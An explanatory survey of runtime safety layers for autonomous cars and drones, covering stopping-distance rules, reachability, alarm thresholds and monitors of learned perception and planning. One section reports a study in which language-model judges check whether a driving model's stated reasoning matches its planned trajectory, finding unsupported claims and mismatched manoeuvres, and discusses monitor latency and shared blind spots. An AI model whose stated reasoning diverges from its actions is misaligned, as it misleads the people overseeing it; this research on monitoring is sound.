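*ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous scenarios for testing, calls the distances in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) "intentionally conservative". It treats this as desirable for a car on the road but unhelpful for finding situations at the edge of what is possible, so it derives a version of the distances based on physical limits. A safety layer needs both versions. It can respond early and gently at the RSS distance, and it must start full braking no later than the physical limit.

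Several proposals would make the rules less obstructive. *Vision Zero* (2019) extends RSS to any pattern of braking, including one that starts early and builds up smoothly, and keeps the safety proof. *SafeCast* (2025), a traffic-prediction system, infers more realistic and less cautious acceleration and braking limits from the recorded movements of nearby vehicles. But most drivers rarely brake as hard as they can, so recorded behaviour is a poor guide to *b*<sub>max</sub>.

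The opposite complaint is that the physics is too simple. Koopman and colleagues, one of whom worked at Intel on a joint project to check and improve RSS, list many reasons why a car's real braking may differ from the number in the formula. On a 10 per cent downhill slope, a car that could brake at 7 metres per second squared on the flat manages only about 6. If ice has reduced the friction coefficient to 0.1, gravity on that slope cancels the braking force. Bends also reduce braking, because tyres share their grip between turning and stopping. A car with 7 metres per second squared of grip uses 5 to hold a bend of 80 metres' radius at 20 metres per second. The two forces act at right angles, so 4.9 is left for braking.

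Koopman and colleagues also found a crash that the formula does not detect. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second, able to brake at 8 metres per second squared, comes up behind a lorry travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake only at 2. If both brake at once, each stops in 25 metres, so the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But the car gains 8.3 metres on the lorry before their speeds match, so with any smaller gap it would hit the lorry while both were still braking. The original proof excludes this case by assuming that the front vehicle has the stronger brakes, which is often untrue when that vehicle is a lorry. Koopman and colleagues correct the formula by also calculating the gap needed at the moment when the speeds are equal, and using the larger result.

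Assuming the worst about every slope, tyre and brake would restore the guarantee, but hardly anyone would want to ride in the car. They instead propose dividing the operational design domain into many small regions, each with strict limits and its own proof. The gap could then be short on a dry, level road and long on an icy hill. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has correctly identified its region. This is a narrower problem, although the car still has to detect ice before reaching it.

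Another objection is to how RSS assigns blame, which falls on the vehicle that failed to make the proper response. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) argues that this can blame the wrong party when a vehicle departs from the proper response in a way that helps other road users. Blame is mostly irrelevant to the designer of a safety layer. The layer should brake for a pedestrian who runs out illegally, even when RSS would hold the car blameless, because she would be just as badly hurt. The fifth RSS rule, which is to avoid any crash you can, also supports braking.

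### Brakes that weaken during a trip

The braking figures in RSS are fixed, but a car's brakes can overheat on a long descent. *Safe and Protected* (Hoffmann, Fröhlich and colleagues, 2026) connects RSS to the car's protection mechanisms, which detect early signs of a fault and may restrict an actuator before it fails. The system uses these signs to predict when a restriction will take effect, and changes the RSS braking and acceleration figures beforehand.

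If the rear car's *b*<sub>min</sub> falls from 4 to 3 metres per second squared, the minimum gap at 20 metres per second rises from 34 to 52 metres. If the change came without notice, a car following at the old minimum gap would be 18 metres too close. With ten seconds' notice, it can open the extra distance by driving about 2 metres per second slower than the car in front.

Hoffmann and colleagues prove that the adjusted rules keep the original RSS guarantee, and report that the checks used less than 1 per cent of the platform's processing capacity. They demonstrated the driving behaviour only in simulators. The method also works only for faults that develop gradually, so it cannot warn of a burst brake line.

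### Working backwards from the crash

Short formulas exist only for simple situations. In more complex ones, engineers can find the point of no return using *backward reachability*, which starts from the crash and calculates which earlier states lead to it no matter what the controller does.

Take a toy car that moves in one-second steps. In each step it can cut its speed by up to 2 metres per second, and it then travels for one second at the new speed. From 6 metres per second it would travel 4 metres, then 2, and then stop, so it needs 6 metres. A computer can reach the same answer backwards:

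1. Mark every state in which the car has hit the wall.
2. Mark every state from which all the available commands lead to a marked state. At 6 metres per second, this marks all distances below 4 metres.
3. Repeat step 2. The next pass adds the distances from 4 up to 6 metres, because even full braking now leads to a state that the earlier pass marked.
4. Stop when a pass adds nothing new. The unmarked states are the viability kernel.

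Disturbances, such as gusts or slippery patches, make step 2 stricter. The computer then marks a state if, for every command, some possible disturbance leads to a marked state. Suppose a slippery road can halve the toy car's braking in any step. In the worst case, the car travels 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 metres before stopping, so it needs 15 metres instead of 6. The engineer has to assume a limit on the size of the disturbance, because the computer would mark every state if gusts could be infinitely strong.

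Real vehicles move continuously, and Hamilton–Jacobi methods calculate the last moment to intervene for them by solving an equation for the worst-case safety margin in every state. *Determining states of inevitable collision using reachability analysis* (Lawitzky, Nicklas and colleagues, 2014) applies reachability to mobile robots by enlarging the obstacles in state space. Earlier methods tried only a sample of the possible commands and could miss one that would have prevented a collision. The paper's example algorithm covers static surroundings.

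The main difficulty is the amount of computation, which grows rapidly with the number of variables in the vehicle's state. If the state consists of distance and speed, a grid with 100 values for each variable has 10,000 cells. A car on a flat surface has at least four variables (two for position, one for heading and one for speed), which makes 100 million cells. A drone needs twelve, for its position, velocity, tilt and rotation in three dimensions, and the grid then has 10<sup>24</sup> cells. A computer that processed a billion cells a second would take about 30 million years to go through them once. Engineers therefore simplify the model of the vehicle or use an approximation, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that an approximate safe set may be far smaller than the true one.

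Hobbs and colleagues also describe a cheaper method, which is to simulate one backup manoeuvre forwards from the current state. If the simulated car comes to rest without breaking a limit, the current state is safe. This takes little computing and adapts easily when the surroundings change. But it tests only the chosen manoeuvre, so a layer that simulates braking will give up on states from which steering could still have saved the car. The prediction also gets less accurate the further ahead it runs, and a simulation can miss a collision that happens between two of its time steps. At 20 metres per second, a car moves 2 metres in a tenth of a second, which is more than enough to pass through a pedestrian. (Control barrier functions, which some layers use to adjust commands, start from an explicit formula for the safe set and avoid the simulation.)

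### The amber light

A car can reach a point of no return even without an obstacle ahead. When a traffic light turns amber, the car may be too close to stop safely and too far away to cross before red. *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights* (Aniculaesei and Elhajji, 2025) describes this *dilemma zone* with two distances from the stop line. *X*<sub>C</sub> is the shortest distance in which the car can stop safely. *X*<sub>0</sub> is the longest distance from which it can still cross before the amber phase ends. If *X*<sub>C</sub> is larger than *X*<sub>0</sub>, a car between the two distances can neither stop safely nor cross in time.

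Suppose a car approaches a junction at 50 kilometres an hour (13.9 metres per second) and, after a delay of 0.5 seconds, brakes gently at 3 metres per second squared. It needs 39 metres to stop (*X*<sub>C</sub>). If it keeps its speed instead, it covers 42 metres in a three-second amber phase. The junction is 12 metres wide and the car is 5 metres long, so the car can clear the junction in time only if it is within 25 metres (*X*<sub>0</sub>) when the amber phase begins. The dilemma zone is the 14 metres between these two distances.

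Braking at 7 metres per second squared would cut *X*<sub>C</sub> to 21 metres and remove the zone, but a driver close behind may not be able to stop in time. Approaching more slowly has limited benefit because a slow car also takes longer to cross. With gentle braking and these dimensions, the zone exists at every speed. The best remedies are changes to the traffic light's timing. An amber phase of just over four seconds would remove the zone, as would a pause with every direction on red that is long enough for cars that entered on amber to clear the junction.

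Aniculaesei and Elhajji built a runtime monitor for this decision and tested it in simulation at 30, 50 and 70 kilometres an hour, with no traffic light violations. The monitor reacted within 40 to 65 milliseconds at speeds up to 13 metres per second. It correctly identified the relevant light from up to 76 metres away, but closer than 25 metres it had trouble telling that light from others nearby. With the delay and gentle braking used above, a car at 70 kilometres an hour needs 73 metres to stop, so if it detected the light at 76 metres it would have less than a fifth of a second to spare.

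### A drone's last chance to turn back

Even with no obstacles nearby, a drone passes the point of no return once its battery holds less energy than it needs to reach the nearest landing site. Engineers can handle this by adding the remaining energy as a state variable, as Hobbs and colleagues do with fuel in a spacecraft example.

The drone can still get home if

*E* > *PD*/(*v* − *w*) + *E*<sub>land</sub>

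where *E* is the usable energy left, *P* the power the drone draws in flight, *D* the distance to the landing site, *v* the drone's airspeed, *w* the headwind on the way there and *E*<sub>land</sub> the energy for landing. As the headwind approaches the drone's airspeed, the energy needed grows without limit.

A hypothetical drone has 100 watt-hours of usable energy, draws 400 watts, flies at 15 metres per second and needs 8 watt-hours to land. In still air it can fly out for about 6.2 kilometres and must turn back with 54 watt-hours left. With a tailwind of 5 metres per second on the way out, it covers the ground at 20 metres per second but returns at only 10. It can then fly out for only 5.5 kilometres, and must turn back after less than five minutes with 69 watt-hours left.

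An alarm at half charge would therefore come far too late. On the windy flight, the drone would be 9 kilometres away when the alarm sounded and would run out of energy halfway home. The monitor has to recalculate the boundary throughout the flight from the measured wind and power use, and add a reserve for errors in the battery reading. It also has to track which landing sites are open. If the only site within reach closes, the drone is immediately past the point of no return, so a cautious route stays within range of a second site.

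## Monitoring learned perception and planning

The stopping-distance rule and RSS both need the distance to each obstacle, which usually comes from the perception software's object list. If a pedestrian is missing from the list, neither rule can check the distance to her, and both approve a trajectory that would hit her.

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) uses the term "silent failure" for cases where software keeps running normally while its picture of the world is wrong. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a 0.2-metre margin. If a partly hidden pallet leaves only 0.8 metres of reliable clearance, the robot should not proceed. But if its outdated map shows a clear aisle, the controller accepts the command to proceed.

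Some industrial robots rely on lasers that measure distance without any learned software. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that this is not enough on the road, because a simple laser reading cannot distinguish a pedestrian, for whom the car should stop, from a moving vehicle, for which it may only need to slow down slightly. A car that stopped for everything the laser detected would be of little use. The car therefore needs learned perception, and the safety layer needs a way to detect mistakes in that perception.

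### Sensor input

Out-of-distribution detection measures how much a new input differs from the training data, because networks tend to be less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. An input can differ in several ways. Fog or a faulty camera can degrade the whole image. A familiar object can look unusual, like an overturned lorry, or a pedestrian in winter clothes when the training images all date from summer. An object can also belong to no category the network has, as in Ferreira and colleagues' example of a dog crossing the road when the training labels did not include dogs.

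SelfOracle, a monitor from 2020, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary scenes rebuilds unusual ones badly, so the monitor raises an alarm when the error is large. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested two versions of SelfOracle on 100 planned trajectories, nine of them unsafe. They set the error threshold so that about 5 per cent of ordinary images would exceed it; conformal methods can attach a statistical guarantee to such a threshold. One version flagged three of the nine unsafe trajectories and raised false alarms on 16 of the 91 safe ones. The other flagged no unsafe trajectories.

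Even the three detections may overstate how well the method would work on a real car. The simulator's images become distorted when the car leaves the path of the original recording, and this distortion, which real cameras would not produce, raises the error.

The main weakness, which a better autoencoder would not remove, is that an unfamiliar scene is not necessarily unsafe. A strange advertisement beside the road can trigger an alarm while the perception software works perfectly, and the software can miss a pedestrian on an ordinary street without triggering one. Even on test images similar to the training data, the best classifier that Ferreira and colleagues cite was wrong about 9 per cent of the time. They recommend judging a monitor by how well it detects wrong predictions. The warning time is also unpredictable, because a scene may look strange long before any danger arises, or only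 when it is too late.

An older system from the Technical University of Munich learned from the car's failures instead. NVIDIA's *German Researchers Develop Early Warning AI for Self-Driving Systems* describes how the university, working with BMW, trained it on 2,500 real traffic situations. The system looked for patterns in speed, visibility, weather, road conditions and steering angle like those in situations the car had failed to handle. In tests on public roads, it predicted such situations seven seconds ahead with over 85 per cent accuracy. At 20 metres per second, the car travels 140 metres in seven seconds, far more than the 39 metres it needs to stop.

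The system gives a long warning by recognising a type of situation, such as a crowded junction. It has no earlier example to match with a new type of failure, and a warning about a junction does not locate the pedestrian the car is about to hit. The accuracy figure also combines missed and false alarms, so it does not show how often the system would have interrupted a driver unnecessarily. NVIDIA refers readers to a full paper in *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Transportation Systems*. Yu and colleagues cite an earlier conference paper from the same group, *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2020). Introspective failure prediction uses a system's record of past failures to predict when it will fail.

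### The model's internal signals

More recent failure detectors often use signals from inside the model. The simplest is the network's confidence in its answer, but Ferreira and colleagues warn that a network can be wrong with high confidence. Newer methods therefore examine the calculations that lead to the answer.

Yu and colleagues list several monitors from 2026, all for robots that handle objects. One checks for unusual internal features and for contradictions between successive batches of commands. Another estimates the robot's progress on its task from the network's internal activity, so that a lack of progress can reveal a failure.

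A monitor that tracks a network's internal activity can catch problems that aren't visible in the image, for example when a normal-looking scene produces abnormal activity. It is likely to miss errors that involve no unusual activity, such as when the network processes a pedestrian exactly as it processes roadside clutter. The monitor can't begin to warn until the object appears in the sensor data, and delay matters much more in a car than in a robot arm because the car may be travelling at 20 metres per second. Retraining also changes the internal signals, so engineers have to recalibrate the monitor after each update.

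### Disagreement between sensors

A second sensor provides evidence independent of the first perception system. Suppose the lidar detects something solid 60 metres ahead, where the camera system lists no objects. At 20 metres per second, the car would reach the object in three seconds, and it has about one second before it must act.

Comparing two sensors catches a fault that affects only one, but not fog that defeats both. It also doesn't show which sensor is right or whether the difference matters. Failing to detect a car parked far from the planned path is harmless, but failing to detect a pedestrian on the path could be fatal.

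*System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPARQ, a network that assesses whether a missed object makes the planned trajectory unsafe. SPARQ is a Q-network, which estimates how good an action would be in a given situation. Here the action is the planned trajectory. Another monitor must first supply the estimated position and speed of the missed road user. SPARQ then classifies the plan as safe, risky or safety-critical, and can select a better one from a set of alternatives.

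To train SPARQ, the researchers deleted a road user from scenes of recorded traffic in Las Vegas. A planner chose trajectories for the altered scene, and a set of driving rules scored them with the road user restored. SPARQ learned to predict the score. Averaged over the three classes, its accuracy and its *recall* (the share of real cases that a monitor catches) were both 90 per cent. For safety-critical plans, recall was 92 per cent and *precision* (the share of alarms that are correct) was 72 per cent.

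Reachability methods, which assume the worst about the missed road user, caught 92 to 99 per cent of the dangerous plans. But their precision was only 23 to 35 per cent, and they sometimes rejected every available plan except a full stop. SPARQ's main advantage was therefore that it raised fewer false alarms. It checked a batch of about 256 plans in 24 milliseconds, or 42 batches a second.

The test gave SPARQ the missed road user's state directly, which skipped the harder part of the problem, obtaining that state. On the road, the monitor that supplies it may put the pedestrian in the wrong place or fail to detect her. Chakraborty and colleagues also left unfamiliar cities and driving habits to future work.

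One later monitor, Argus (Yu et al., 2025), compares a planned trajectory with the predicted movements of other road users and hands control to a backup controller if it finds a hazard. Others check written driving rules against a map of the objects in the scene and the relations between them.

### The planned trajectory

A trajectory monitor can catch a dangerous plan regardless of its cause, if the monitor has the correct positions of surrounding objects. It can warn only as far ahead as the plan extends, which is typically a few seconds.

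Simple monitors raise many false alarms. Yu and colleagues tested a rule that raises an alarm if another road user is in the area the car could reach within two seconds. It flagged four of the nine unsafe trajectories and 33 of the 91 safe ones. *Causal Scene Narration* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that brakes whenever a collision is less than two seconds away. It cut the simulated car's driving score, which combines progress with penalties for infractions, from 32.5 to 22.0. The car braked unnecessarily so often that it ran out of time on its routes.

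Li and colleagues also built a direction-conflict monitor, which checks whether the plan matches the navigation command. When the command is to turn left, the last point of the planned path must lie more than 20 degrees to the left. This check applies only before the car enters the junction, because a correct path looks straighter once the car has started to turn. A second check detects a car that has applied the throttle for about 1.5 seconds without moving. If either check finds a problem, a rule-based backup controller takes over for at least a second.

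Neither rule fired in 96 logged runs, so the test produced no evidence that the monitor can catch a wrong turn. The monitor took less than 0.1 milliseconds per step.

The monitor's software nevertheless appeared to make the driving worse. Li and colleagues had found that the driving model performed better with text that linked hazards to the manoeuvre, such as an instruction to turn left but yield to a pedestrian. Adding the monitor to this version cut its score from 40.5 to 35.7. They attribute the drop to the surrounding software, which limited steering to 80 per cent of its maximum and throttle to 90 per cent even when there was no alarm. They say that with the hazard text, the model steered harder to avoid hazards, and the limit cut those manoeuvres short.

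This explanation is plausible but not certain. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two scores overlap slightly, and confirming the cause would require a run without the limits. A Simplex layer avoids the problem by passing safe commands through unchanged.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* describes a monitor that stores the checkpoints the car must visit, the areas it must avoid, its destination and its remaining fuel budget. Before the car carries out a high-level command, the monitor predicts the next few steps. If any of them would break a safety limit or make the mission impossible, a fallback controller slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

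Each method was run 108 times in a simple motorway simulator with deliberately faulty commands. The share of successful missions rose from 44 per cent without a monitor to 73 per cent with it. The monitor detected 59 per cent of the mission faults, whereas the monitors that checked only driving safety detected none. A version that checked the current state without predicting ahead detected 41 per cent but did not improve mission success, because it usually acted too late.

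Predicting further ahead helped up to a point. Extending the prediction from one step to four raised the mission success rate from 52 to 72 per cent and reduced fallback activations from about 17 per run to about five. In separate runs without faults, the four-step version wrongly rejected 8 per cent of acceptable commands.

The system had weaknesses besides detection. In all 30 failed runs that the paper analysed, the fallback activated but did not rescue the mission, and 24 of those runs involved a failure of basic driving safety. The monitor also relies on the car's perception of its surroundings, so it would approve a feasible mission even if the route passed through an undetected pedestrian.

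### The model's stated reasoning

Some newer driving models produce a written reason for each manoeuvre, which a monitor can compare with the planned trajectory. Yu and colleagues studied Alpamayo 1.5, an open NVIDIA model with 10 billion parameters. It uses camera images and the car's recent motion to generate a short text, such as an instruction to slow down for a red light, and a trajectory for the next 6.4 seconds. If the text is an instruction to stop but the trajectory continues through the junction, a monitor could in principle raise an alarm before the car gets there.

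The researchers collected 150 pairs of reasoning and trajectory from a simulator that reconstructs real drives. They first checked by hand whether the reasoning matched the scene, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made logical sense. Fifty of the 150 texts failed, 43 of them because they contained a claim the scene did not support. One included an instruction to keep a distance from a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane. The reasoning was reliable in 40 of 52 cases of following another vehicle, but in only 16 of 42 lane changes.

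Among the 100 reliable cases, 26 trajectories did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of these (27 per cent) were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 trajectories that did (3 per cent). A mismatch was therefore a useful warning sign, although most mismatches were harmless.

Yu and colleagues then tried to automate the comparison. Their simplest monitor matched phrases in the text with labels for the car's movements. A second gave the text and the trajectory's coordinates to a *judge*, usually a language model, which scored their consistency from 1 to 5. The best monitor also gave the judge the trajectory's position relative to the lane.

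Lane position matters because following a bend can look like a change of direction. In one case, the text instruction was to move slightly left around a rubbish bin, but the trajectory ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's initial heading because the road curved right. Within its lane, the car moved from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left, as instructed.

The researchers measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall:

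F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The phrase-matching monitor scored 0.38. The four judges scored 0.56 to 0.62 with coordinates alone and 0.65 to 0.82 when lane information was added. The best judge, Claude Opus 5.5, caught 21 of the 26 inconsistencies and wrongly flagged four of the 74 consistent trajectories.

A monitor that detects inconsistency does not necessarily detect danger. The table compares several monitors on the 9 unsafe and 91 safe trajectories, and on a separate set of 15 unsafe trajectories from hazardous scenes.

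| Monitor | What it reads | Unsafe flagged (of 9) | False alarms (of 91) | Hazardous set flagged (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle (better version on the first set) | Camera images | 3 | 16 | 1 |
| Two-second rule | Positions of road users | 4 | 33 | 4 |
| Phrase matching | Reasoning and trajectory | 2 | 20 | 4 |
| Lane-aware, Claude Opus 5.5 | Reasoning, trajectory and lane | 7 | 18 | 7 |
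| Lane-aware, Jev 1.14 | Reasoning, trajectory and lane | 7 | 38 | 10 |

The lane-aware monitor performed better than the other methods in the comparison, but those were simple baselines. The simulator did not provide some of the information that stronger monitors such as Argus need.

Yu and colleagues say that checking for inconsistency is not a complete safety monitor on its own. Two of the nine unsafe trajectories matched the reasoning behind them, as did five of the 15 in the hazardous set, so even a perfect consistency check would have approved them. False alarms were also common, because many mismatches are harmless.

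The monitor also depends on reliable reasoning, and people had selected the cases with reliable reasoning by hand. Of the 17 unsafe trajectories in the full set of 150, eight were among the cases with unreliable reasoning. A perfect consistency monitor restricted to reliable reasoning would have caught only seven of the 17. A deployed car would need to reject unreliable reasoning automatically, which the researchers leave to future work.

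The results come from one driving model, and one person labelled most of the cases. The alarms did not control the car, so the study did not test whether acting on them would prevent crashes. Other models may behave differently. Yu and colleagues cite a study which found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning influenced its actions, while the reasoning of another model, ORION, did not.

### Slow monitors and shared blind spots

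The main objection to using a large model as a monitor is that it may be too slow or may make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Measured times support the concern about speed for some monitors. These times come from different computers and tasks, so only large differences between them are informative.

| Monitor | Time per check | Distance travelled at 20 m/s | Detection result |
|---|---|---|---|
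| Mission-level | 0.08 ms | Under 1 cm | 59% of mission faults |
| Direction-conflict | Under 0.1 ms | Under 1 cm | Never fired |
| Phrase matching | 2.1 ms | 4 cm | F1 0.38 |
| SPARQ | 24 ms | 0.5 m | 92% of safety-critical plans |
| Lane-aware, Jev 1.14 | 0.10 s | 2 m | F1 0.65 |
| Lane-aware, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.75 s | 75 m | F1 0.78 |
| Lane-aware, Qwen3.5-4B | 30.5 s | 610 m | F1 0.71 |
| Lane-aware, Claude Opus 5.5 | Not measured | Unknown | F1 0.82 |

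Alpamayo produces a new plan every tenth of a second. Only Jev, the least accurate of the judges that Yu and colleagues timed, came close to that rate. A car at 20 metres per second would travel almost twice its stopping distance before DeepSeek returned a typical verdict. One check in 20 took more than 12 seconds, by which time the 6.4-second plan would be over. Checking fewer plans would reduce the computing load but not the delay before each verdict.

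Qwen was the slowest because it generated thousands of words and symbols of hidden reasoning before each answer. It has 4 billion parameters, fewer than the driving model, so size was not the main cause of the delay. Jev generates no text and returns a probability for each possible score. Raising Jev's alarm slightly earlier would make up for its short delay but would not remove its false alarms.

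Shared blind spots are harder to measure, but they depend heavily on what information the monitor receives. The small Qwen judge with lane information scored 0.71, while Claude Opus 5.5 without it scored 0.61. Different models can make the same mistake when they lack the same information. For example, Qwen and DeepSeek both sometimes treated mild acceleration as a failure to keep a safe distance, because neither had received the distance to the vehicle ahead.

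The consistency judges receive no camera images. If Alpamayo misses a pedestrian, its reasoning can omit her while its trajectory runs through her, and the judges will find the two consistent. A larger judge given the same inputs could not correct the error. SPARQ's training labels came from the same rule-based system that generated the plans, so its 90 per cent accuracy measures agreement with that system's criteria for danger, including any mistakes in them.

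A monitor that uses a different model from the driving model can still fail from the same cause. If the monitor can apply the brakes, it needs evidence that does not depend on the driving model's perception, such as a separate lidar check for solid objects, and it has to respond within a fraction of a second. A slower monitor can review plans after a trip, when a 30-second delay does no harm.

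## Setting the alarm threshold

Most monitors of learned software produce a number, such as a predicted danger score or a reconstruction error, and the safety layer intervenes when that number passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more real dangers but also causes more unnecessary braking. Missed dangers and unnecessary braking can both injure people, so the right threshold depends on how often each will happen and how much harm it does.

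### One false alarm in a million

A monitor that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million produces a false alarm, the car brakes needlessly about once every 28 hours. A thousand such cars, each driving ten hours a day, would together brake needlessly 360 times a day.

Real emergencies are much rarer. Suppose the primary controller makes a mistake that calls for an override once in 5,000 hours. Even if the monitor catches every such mistake, it raises about 180 false alarms for each correct alarm. To make half of its alarms correct, the engineer would have to cut the false alarm rate to about one in 180 million checks.

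Requiring two alarms in a row before braking would cut a false alarm rate of one in a million to one in a trillion only if the errors were independent. Two camera images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a shadow that causes a false alarm in the first will probably cause one in the second. Waiting for the second alarm also delays the braking.

### Weighing a crash against a jolt

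Let *p* be the probability of a crash if the layer does nothing, *H* the harm of that crash and *B* the average harm of braking for nothing. If braking would prevent the crash, the layer should brake when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which means when

*p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*)

If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the safety layer should brake once the probability of a crash reaches 0.1 per cent. An irreversible harm therefore justifies a low threshold, as long as a needless stop usually does no damage.

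*B* is not zero, though, because a car that brakes hard may be hit from behind. If one needless stop in 2,000 led to a serious crash, the fleet of a thousand cars described above would cause one about every six days. The risk also depends on traffic. If a motorcycle is close behind, the chance of a serious crash might be one in 20, and the threshold should then rise to nearly 5 per cent.

NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) shows that this harm occurs in practice. In investigating sudden hard braking, the regulator found that Zoox vehicles, in a fleet of 258, had contributed to four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or motorcyclist, and three caused injuries. The recall notice, NHTSA (2025), gives two examples of what could set off the braking: a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk, and a motorcyclist coming up fast from behind.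 In the second case, braking hard makes a collision more likely.

Heavy trucks have had similar trouble. According to Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*, US investigators examining false emergency braking on Freightliner and Western Star trucks had reviewed 24 reports of a crash, 13 of an alleged injury and one of a death, though they may not have confirmed the cause of each. No threshold can fix the fault behind the Paccar recall. The radar software reverted to a default setting that placed the radar too far to the left, so vehicles in the next lane could register as being in the truck's path and wrongly give the monitor a high score.

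### A threshold from past failures

The formula above takes a probability, but a monitor's score is rarely a probability. A score of 0.05 does not necessarily mean a 5 per cent chance of a crash. Conformal prediction avoids this problem by using only the order of the scores. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) adapted it to warning systems for drivers and robots in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*.

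The engineer collects *n* past situations that ended badly, or would have done without an intervention, along with the monitor's danger score for each. The engineer also picks *α*, the share of dangerous situations that the monitor may miss. The rest is short:

1. Sort the *n* danger scores from lowest to highest.
2. Calculate *k*, which is *α*(*n* + 1) rounded down.
3. Raise an alarm whenever a new score is at or above the *k*-th lowest score on the list.

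With 99 examples and a tolerated miss rate of 5 per cent, *k* is 0.05 × 100 = 5. If the five lowest scores are 0.31, 0.36, 0.40, 0.44 and 0.47, the monitor raises an alarm at 0.47 or above.

The proof is mostly counting. The 99 old scores divide the number line into 100 gaps, including the two open ends. If the next dangerous situation is of the same kind as the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall into any gap. The monitor misses it only if the score falls into one of the five gaps below 0.47, so the chance of a miss is 5 in 100. In general the chance is *k*/(*n* + 1), which is never more than *α*, and ties between scores can only reduce it.

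This argument holds even if the score is poor. Luo and colleagues showed this with a monitor that predicted failed grasps by a robot gripper. When they replaced its score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the limit, but the monitor raised an alarm on 90 to 95 per cent of successful grasps. With the real score, it raised false alarms on 11 per cent of successful grasps at a tolerated miss rate of 5 per cent, and on 4 per cent at a tolerated miss rate of 10 per cent.

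Luo and colleagues tested the monitor on recorded traffic from Boston and Singapore, where it had to predict that another road user would come too close. Even with only 50 to 70 unsafe examples, they kept the false alarm rate well below 1 per cent. That is good enough for a warning but perhaps not for automatic braking, because at ten independent checks a second, even a rate of 0.1 per cent would mean a false alarm every 100 seconds on average.

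### Too few examples, or the wrong ones

With 18 examples and a tolerated miss rate of 5 per cent, *α*(*n* + 1) is 0.95, which rounds down to *k* = 0. There is no zeroth-lowest score, so this rule can guarantee the miss rate only by raising an alarm every time. With a nineteenth example, *k* is 1 and the monitor can use the lowest score as its threshold. Luo and colleagues suggest using slightly more than this minimum, or about 30 examples for a 5 per cent miss rate.

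The smallest miss rate that *n* examples can support is therefore 1/(*n* + 1). *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) used 25 unsafe trajectories to build a warning system for a quadcopter, so the lowest miss rate it could guarantee was about 4 per cent. A competing classifier needed ten of the 25 set aside for calibration, which raised its minimum to 9 per cent. Adding safe trajectories to the data reduced false alarms without weakening the guarantee.

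A designer who tolerates one missed alarm in 10,000 dangerous situations needs at least 9,999 dangerous examples to set the threshold. Failures are rare, so hardly anyone could collect that many on the road, and simulated examples may not resemble real ones closely enough for the proof of that miss rate to apply.

Even with enough examples, the 5 per cent is an average over all the sets of examples that the engineer might have collected. For one particular set of 99, the true miss rate will usually lie somewhere between 2 and 9 per cent. A conventional guarantee fixes the miss rate for the threshold actually in use, but it takes more data. By the formula that Luo and colleagues give, 95 per cent confidence in a 5 per cent miss rate needs about 600 unsafe examples. (If a test produces no misses at all, 59 are enough.)

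The proof also holds only if the old and new examples are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. If the engineer collected the 99 examples in dry weather and fog lowers the danger scores, far more than 5 per cent of the dangers in fog may fall below 0.47. Even if the examples include fog, and a fifth of all dangers occur in it, the monitor could miss 17 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the others and still miss only 5 per cent overall. Luo and colleagues leave to future work a guarantee that holds separately for a particular condition, such as rain.

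The threshold depends only on the unsafe examples, so a change in how often danger occurs does not affect it. Engineers can therefore seek out dangerous situations to collect those examples. But once the safety layer is running, it prevents some of the crashes that would have shown which situations were unsafe. If it brakes and nothing happens, someone has to work out, usually by simulation, whether there would have been a crash.

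Misses can also come in clusters. Luo and colleagues point out that clustering hardly matters to one driver, who may face a single collision in a lifetime, but may matter to a company with a large fleet. For example, a fog bank could hide pedestrians from a hundred cars in the same hour. The miss rates in their driving tests varied little between trials, which they find reassuring. But they drew only one trajectory from each scene, so the tests provide little evidence about many cars in the same fog.

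### A conformal monitor that reads camera images

*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor meant to handle differences between scenes. The monitor draws the planned trajectory on the front camera image and gives it to a vision-language model (a network that takes in both images and text) with a fixed prompt about whether the plan is safe. A small classifier converts the model's internal signals just before the answer into a danger score. The alarm threshold is *localized*, meaning that past examples similar to the current scene count for more. A second set of examples is then used to correct the threshold.

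The data came from CARLA, a driving simulator, and covered 30 scenarios involving a vehicle that brakes hard, pedestrians on the road or a wall. A plan counted as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds caused a collision. The researchers tolerated a miss rate of 10 per cent and tested two models, Qwen3-VL and Cosmos-Reason2, on 15,321 images from scenarios excluded from the calibration data.

| Method | Model | Unsafe plans missed | False alarms on safe plans |
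|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer | Qwen | 95.4% | 0.3% |
| Model's own answer | Cosmos | 60.9% | 1.9% |
| Conformal, same threshold in every scene | Qwen | 22.5% | 27.7% |
| Conformal, same threshold in every scene | Cosmos | 19.5% | 30.4% |
| Conformal, localized threshold | Qwen | 10.4% | 51.8% |
| Conformal, localized threshold | Cosmos | 11.6% | 44.5% |

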